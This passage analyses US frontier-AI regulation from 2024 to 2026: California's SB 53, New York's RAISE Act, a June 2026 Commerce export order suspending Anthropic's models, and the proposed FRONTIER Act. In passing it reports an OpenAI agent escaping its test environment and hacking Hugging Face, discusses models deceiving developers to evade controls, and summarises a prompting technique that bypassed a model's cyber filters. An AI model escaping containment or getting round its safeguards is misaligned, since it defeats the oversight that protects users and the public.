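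His objection about small models is fair, and Hooker made the same one against compute thresholds in general. But a law that covered dangerous small models would have applied to more companies, including startups, which is the opposite of what most opponents wanted. His second objection resembles the position IBM took at the 2023 Senate hearing. It suits loan decisions better than catastrophic risk, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whether or not its developer sells it for use in hospitals.

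Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted. He asked a group of academics to analyze the risks of frontier models, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) neither endorse nor reject any particular bill. They recommend that developers publish more about their systems, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that someone collect reports of accidents. They treat training compute and number of users as two possible but imperfect measures for thresholds, and argue that legislators should decide what a rule is for before choosing the measure that fits. They add that legislators need a way to replace the measure as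 well as adjust the number.

### The case for regulating companies

A month later Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that legal duties should depend on characteristics of the company rather than of any model. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, a company could have duties because it spends more than a set amount on AI research.

Their evidence begins with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month of the veto. It worked through a problem at length before answering and beat other leading models in mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at the same tasks. It is disputed whether o1 would have met SB 1047's threshold, but o1-mini almost certainly would not have. Other developers soon copied o1's method.

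Training compute is also becoming hard to count. A drafter has to decide whether to include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a run that failed and restarted from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training. If a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, the drafter also has to decide whether to cover small models built on that design. Each question has several defensible answers. States may choose different ones, and companies will look for the answer that keeps them just under the threshold.

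Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want a trigger based on dangerous abilities either, such as the capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on developers to do most of this looking.

More fundamentally, they argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and build its own system, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safeguards. Many small agents working together might be as dangerous as one large model. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not change after they leave the factory.

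The sample language in their proposal would cover anyone that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They leave open what duties this would trigger, and say the duties could range from publishing safety information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A company-based trigger could therefore be combined with a license requirement.

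Rules that apply to companies based on their spending face two objections. A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and there would be few firms to watch. The more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies would not cover those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient, but they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

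The choice between regulating models and regulating companies matters less for catastrophic misuse than they suggest, because a pathogen designed with one company's model is as dangerous as one designed with another's, whatever each company spends. Their argument is stronger for theft, sabotage and loss of control inside a company, where the danger depends on how the company is run.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or audit requirement. It still starts with a compute threshold, under which a frontier developer must have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500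 million in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out what a large developer owes:

- It publishes a framework describing how it identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and uses outside assessors. It has to follow that framework, review it every year and explain any important change publicly within 30 days.
- With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
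- About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. The EU's Act may not reach such internal use.

A frontier developer with lower revenue has far fewer duties. When it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it must post basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under this law. Its safety staff can still sue over retaliation.

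SB 53 also drops the separate test for fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been covered under SB 1047 but apparently is not under SB 53.

Newsom had objected that the vetoed bill covered only the most expensive models, but the law he signed exempts some developers of those models from nearly all its requirements. The legislature acknowledged this limited coverage in the law's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need more legislation. The difference was that the new law imposed lighter duties. Because it mostly requires publication, it gives less reason for false confidence than a law that promises prevention, and mistakes about whom it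 covers do less harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed defined large developers by their spending on computing, with no revenue test. JD Supra reports that it covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, with an exemption for universities doing academic research. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough specificity, according to Davis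 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

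In some respects New York remains stricter. Under New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk in its framework, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York also requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks applies directly in New York, where the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules without new legislation.

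New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years. The requirement resembles a license, but nothing in that section lets the department refuse a complete statement. A company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. Large developers also share the cost of running the system. If the department divided a hypothetical $10 million equally among ten companies, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for Google.

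Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which likewise applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Because all three states use this cut-off, a developer can work out its tier once, which avoids some of the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
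| Published | Safety protocol, audit report | Safety framework, risk summaries for each new model | Safety framework, in more detail |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
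| Start of main duties | Never in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Because California's heavier duties depend on revenue, a company with few sales can train a dangerous model without triggering them. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion that September and said it would sell no product until it had built a superintelligent system. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California would not require a framework or a risk assessment from it. Since it wouldn't be releasing the model, it wouldn't have to post the basic facts either. Its main duty would be to report incidents. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in February doesn't face the heavier duties until the next January.

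The affiliate rule closes part of this gap. If Google or Meta controls a laboratory, the parent's revenue is added to the laboratory's own. The revenue of large investors in an independent laboratory generally is not added, because investors are affiliates only if they control the laboratory or share its owner.

New York's original test would have covered the laboratory once its spending passed $100 million, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it at $1 billion. Even the higher figure would miss few developers. On the proportions given earlier, a developer with a single $250 million training run probably spends over $1 billion in total on research and development compute. A spending trigger at that level therefore covers roughly the same companies as a compute threshold, whether or not they have customers.

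SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The table applies those standards to the main candidates.

| Test | Can the company tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | What it misses |
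|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by estimate | Partly, from chips and data centers | Efficient or distilled models |
| Training cost | Yes, but it depends on chip prices | Partly, with price assumptions | Capable models that are cheap to train |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes for listed companies, less easily for private ones | Funded laboratories without sales |
| Research spending | Mostly, from budgets | Only with access to company accounts | Capable developers that spend little |
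| Number of users | No, only after release | Partly | Stolen models and internal use |

A revenue threshold is simple and easy to verify, which probably explains its appeal to legislators. It also helps competition, because a developer takes on the heavier duties only when it has income to pay for them. If compliance costs $3 million to $20 million a year, the range given earlier, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% to 4% of that revenue on it. That is a weak reason to stay below the threshold, though firms in other industries have stayed below thresholds for less obvious gains.

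Legislators could keep most of that advantage and close the worst of the gap by covering any company that meets either a revenue or a spending threshold. A laboratory that can spend $1 billion on research can afford to write a safety framework. The Department of Technology can recommend this change, but only the legislature can make it. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026.

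### What has happened since January 2026

There is still little evidence about SB 53, partly because the law keeps incident reports confidential. The state's first anonymized summary is not due before 1 January 2027, so the public doesn't know how many reports there have been. No developer appears to have published its compliance costs or announced that it delayed, withheld or moved a model because of the law.

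The clearest effect of the law is that companies have published safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. By Anthropic's account, much of it builds on practices the company had followed since 2023, and other laboratories had similar ones. If that is right, the law has changed little for the leading companies. Its costs fall hardest on the next company to pass $500 million in annual revenue, which has to develop these practices from scratch.

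Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, sees the law's benefit as preventing companies from quietly dropping their commitments when competition gets harder. Companies can still drop them openly by publishing a weaker framework and giving a reason. Anthropic also keeps a separate voluntary policy that may go further than the law requires and that it can change more freely. Because SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, a cautious lawyer would advise promising less.

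The summer's escapes show how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report to California. SB 1047 would have covered a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, so the attorney general would have had a much stronger claim to a report within 72 hours.

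The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small for the companies that face it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The fine may still matter, because a company could lose customers after a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise.

### Outside checks

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give what a California State Assembly analysis calls the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Two California measures of 2026 address the supply of auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 concerns enrolling AI auditors with the state.

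Approving auditors could help entrants, since a new company without a record could buy an assessment that customers and insurers trust. But if only three or four organizations were qualified to assess a frontier model, they might serve the largest developers first, as their most valuable clients, and a newcomer might wait months. That delay would matter little while assessment is voluntary, but if a later law required assessment before release, a newcomer's entry would depend on a private firm's schedule.

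## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control law to require Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. By contrast, the laws that states were passing at the time let developers release models without approval.

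### From a voluntary review to an order

On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed security agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days before lobbying cut the period to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

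Trump's order used no compute threshold. Agencies were to write a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". This is close to the capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023, except that the test is secret. As hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out, a startup can calculate whether it will cross a compute threshold, but under the June order it can learn whether a model is covered only by approaching the government.

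The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot rely on that section to impose such a requirement, but they keep the powers that other laws give them.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its filters. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding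 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company had 90 minutes to take two models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter. According to its report, reprinted as NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a license, until further notice, before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

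Two weeks of talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

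OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, reportedly at officials' request. As far as the public record shows, the request was not based on a license requirement.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that had run Biden's reporting survey. The bureau can use such a letter to privately notify a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export, without first proposing a rule or taking public comments. It has mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in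 the world.

The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reliance on the regulation odd, because the restriction applied to Canadians as much as to Russians and the letter named no military-intelligence use.

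Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis published three days after the letter, separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling. A model's trained parameters fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Particular answers, such as working attack code, might also count as technology. The letter restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit under the law.

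A 2016 rule by the same bureau said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet showing a foreigner that version doesn't count as an export. Anyone can also distill any model that answers questions, so if Commerce's argument succeeded, it could require a license for nearly every American AI service with foreign users.

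In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law was inadequate. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled that question.

Four House members from both parties had also written to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that it did not have to consult other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review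 applications for export licenses alongside Commerce, but Commerce can impose a license requirement through an "is informed" letter without their approval.

### Licensing by official discretion

Bloomberg's journalists wrote on 15 June that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then moved to create one (*Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane reached a similar view in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), arguing that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary review compulsory in practice. Kessler nearly confirmed this. Asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of government "presidential regulation",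 in which the executive controls an industry through powers already delegated to the president and skips the usual rulemaking.

The strength of the pressure depends on what a developer expects to lose. If the review delayed a new model by the full 30 days, and the worst outcome of skipping it were another 18-day suspension, a developer that cared only about lost sales would skip it, because even a certain suspension would cost less than the wait. With a one-in-four chance of suspension, the suspension would have to last more than 120 days to make waiting worthwhile. But Rasser expects a review to run mostly alongside the safety testing that developers already do. If it added only three days, waiting would be worthwhile once the chance of an 18-day suspension passed one in six. Developers also have to consider criminal penalties, angry customers and the June letter's lack of an end date.

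The arrangement's weakness for developers is that cooperation did not protect Anthropic. The company had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but it still received the letter three days after release. A license normally constrains the authority as well as the company, since the authority has accepted the product and needs grounds to reverse that decision. The table compares the June letter with a license under a well-drafted statute.

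| | June 2026 letter | License under a well-drafted statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | One named company | Every developer that meets a published test |
| What the company must show | No stated criteria | Standards set in advance |
| Time limit for a decision | None | A fixed deadline |
| Way to contest the decision | No hearing or appeal | A hearing, then the courts |
| After permission | Commerce may reimpose the requirement | The authority needs grounds listed in the law |

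Not every proposed statute would fill the right-hand column. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, for example, set no level of danger at which the authority must refuse. Congress could also let developers release models without prior approval and give officials an emergency power that requires written findings and has time limits, as some 2026 federal bills would.

There is a case for discretion. A letter to one company imposes no paperwork on others, including startups with harmless models. Officials can act on a finding about an actual model instead of relying on its training compute, and they can act quickly. A Commerce spokesman pointed out that the department had addressed its concerns in two weeks. A new licensing office with a backlog might have taken far longer. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

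These advantages depend on officials choosing the right model for the right reasons, and the letter gave outsiders no way to check whether they had. Spencer Fane adds that, under the letter of 30 June, Commerce may bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Neither condition has a published definition, and the detailed terms of the commitments are undisclosed.

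### How dangerous the flaw was

The government never published its evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side on social media. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make a cyber weapon operable. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and sent the letter as a last resort after it refused.

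In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, Anthropic described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a later account, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

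Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and no outside group has published a replication. But the claim is easy to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler insisted that the department had acted on its own evaluation and not on a phone call, though he said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for the assessment. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It isn't clear whether they had reached that view by 12 June.

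If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension gave almost no protection against the reported technique, because an attacker could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 or by downloading Kimi K2.7. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told *Axios* that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The suspension could still have been a useful precaution, because officials who learn of one bypass don't know whether a worse one exists, and a few weeks offline gives them time to look. Mythos-level hacking ability would be a serious danger if a broad bypass exposed it to hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said that nobody had found a broad bypass by 30 June.

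The order did change some things. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, and said it would quickly report serious bypasses. It might have built the filter without an order, since it usually patches such flaws, but its commitments to government go further than its previous arrangements.

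Security also suffered while the order was in force. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their systems lost it for two weeks, and those outside the United States lost it for longer. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter, sent 14 days after the first, restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees.

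The case supports one argument for emergency orders over licenses. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on servers it controlled or rented, so it could withdraw the model within hours of a warning. A license to release would have helped only if examiners had found the flaw in advance, and thousands of hours of testing had not led anyone to block the launch. An emergency order would have been useless against an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published.

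### Who gained and who lost

Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable for 18 days while its American rivals' models stayed on sale, which gave those rivals an opportunity to win customers. But OpenAI's next model also came out under restrictions, which must have reduced any gain. Nobody has published figures on how many customers switched.

Amazon's part in the episode worried Rasser more than any lost sales. A competitor of Anthropic took a private report to a cabinet secretary, and the government acted on it without outside validation or a public record. He considers this a form of capture and argues that an independent agency would be less exposed to it than a system that depends on which chief executive can reach which secretary. His description leaves out that Amazon is also Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller, and stood to lose money from a shutdown. Amazon's researchers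 may simply have reported what they found, but the process would have worked the same way for a rival with worse motives.

Customers had to be on a list to regain access early. More than 100 American institutions got Mythos 5 back five days before Fable 5 returned to the public, and nobody published criteria for choosing them. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. According to *Chatham House*, the European Union secured access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

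Foreign developers, especially those that publish open weights, may gain the most in the long run. Customers who can lose access to a model overnight have a reason to keep a copy of one that nobody can switch off. William Reinsch, who once ran the export-control agency, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on goods such as night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption led buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to build alternatives. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 governments funding about 135 projects to build their own AI. Most of those projects must predate the June letter, so the count shows existing demand for independence but not how much the letter added to it.

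If the letter had gone to an entrant with one model and a budget of $100 million a year, the company would have spent about $5 million over the 18 days with no income. Most well-funded startups could survive that, but they might not survive a requirement with no end date, which would also make it hard to raise more money. Anthropic had other models to sell, a valuation above $900 billion, and staff who already knew the officials from working with them for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order.

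The settlement could also raise the cost of entry. Anthropic offered the government dedicated research teams, significant computing power and technical staff to help with evaluations. If officials come to expect the same from the next developer, a small company will struggle to provide it. Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A published scale would have helped everyone in June, and the reported technique would probably have scored low on the first measure. But all the companies writing it are established, though Anthropic has invited others to join.

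### An incumbent as the first target

The order poses a problem for the view that licensing protects the leading companies, because it first hit one of them. Before the episode, an opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race*, had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting regulation to keep competitors out. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic then became the first company to lose a model to such a power, but did not have that protection. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose Anthropic's approach to regulation, also criticized the intervention, calling it "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" in a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.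 They expect companies to hold back new models.

An administration can use its discretion against an incumbent as easily as it can use it to protect one. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. That history makes retaliation a plausible motive, as does the government's reported lack of plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But Fable 5 was briefly the most capable model widely available to consumers, so officials worried about hacking would have had reason to restrict it first, whoever had made it. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether retaliation or concern about hacking explains the order.

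The outcome of the June order is weak evidence about how officials would treat smaller developers. The most capable models come from a few large companies, so an order aimed at hacking ability was likely to reach one of them first. Whether discretion favors incumbents will depend on how officials treat a newcomer with a model as strong as Fable 5, and no newcomer has had one yet. Commerce ended the license requirement by negotiation, and no grant or refusal of a license has become public.

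## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal bills of 2026

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which would put such orders under fixed rules. The bill would require the largest developers to open their safety measures to licensed outside assessors, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model for a limited time. Developers would not need permission to train or release models.

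### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as California's SB 53, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above this threshold. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must pass two tests, one based on what it and its affiliates earned over the previous 36 months and the other on what they spent.

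| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report about every three months on risks from internal use |
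| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The federal bill's large tier begins at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, averaged over three years. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue in a single year, so the federal bill would cover much younger companies. Its spending test would exempt few of them, since a $1 billion trigger covers roughly the same companies as the compute threshold. Its revenue test would exempt a laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, but only until it earns its first $50 million.

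The very large tier would cover the leading developers. Anthropic's research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 alone came to more than half of the $10 billion threshold. At their last reported pace, MiniMax and Z.ai would spend about $420 million and $650 million on research and development compute over three years, so neither would count as large.

A developer in any tier would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the reporting rules, whereas California fines only large developers. Each day would count as a new violation.

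Two definitions in the bill need fixing. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The federal text counts the original run along with any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a court could decide that a startup crosses the threshold by fine-tuning someone else's large model. The definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly.

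### Licensed verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and staff. A licensed organization would judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus proposed a similar test to the Senate in 2023, but this bill would let a developer release its model without waiting for the verdict.

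When a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to reply in writing, and the verifier then has a week to state whether the reply is adequate. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The procedure does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

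The developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That immunity should attract more organizations to the work, but it would also remove one reason to do it carefully.

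A shortage of verifiers would do little harm to newcomers, because only developers in the very large tier need one and no model release depends on the verifier's findings. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on barriers to entry in the market for verifiers, but not in the market for AI models.

### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, renewable only with new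 findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day and, if willful, bring up to ten years in prison.

A developer would have ten days after a provisional order to demand a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would bear the burden of justifying the order. But the Secretary could pick the hearing officer, and courts could review only constitutional claims until a final order replaced the provisional one. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill they would have ended before a court could consider any other challenge. Lutnick would still have had to give his reasons, state what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. He would also have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if Anthropic's account of the flaw is right.

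This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other action taken on that ground. An official could try to get around this limit by giving a different reason or, as Lutnick did in June, no reason.

A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. A company that has only one model and spends $333 million a year, the average at the bottom of the large tier, would spend about $123 million in that time. Orders should be rare, but the company's investors would have to allow for the chance of one.

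### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill would require the official to set each threshold so that it covers the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and no others, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could not lower it in response.

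The one-way rule assures entrants that no regulator can bring them under the law halfway through training a model planned at, say, 6 × 10^25 operations. If cheaper chips push routine models past 10^26, the regulator can exempt them. Companies could lobby for such exemptions, but the leading ones could not persuade the regulator to extend the law's duties to their smaller rivals.

The drawback is a growing gap in safety coverage. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, by the first two-year review a developer could match a model that only just met the threshold when the law passed using about a tenth of the compute. The developer would not have to report the new model, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, because that power covers only frontier models. Each increase in the threshold would narrow the power further.

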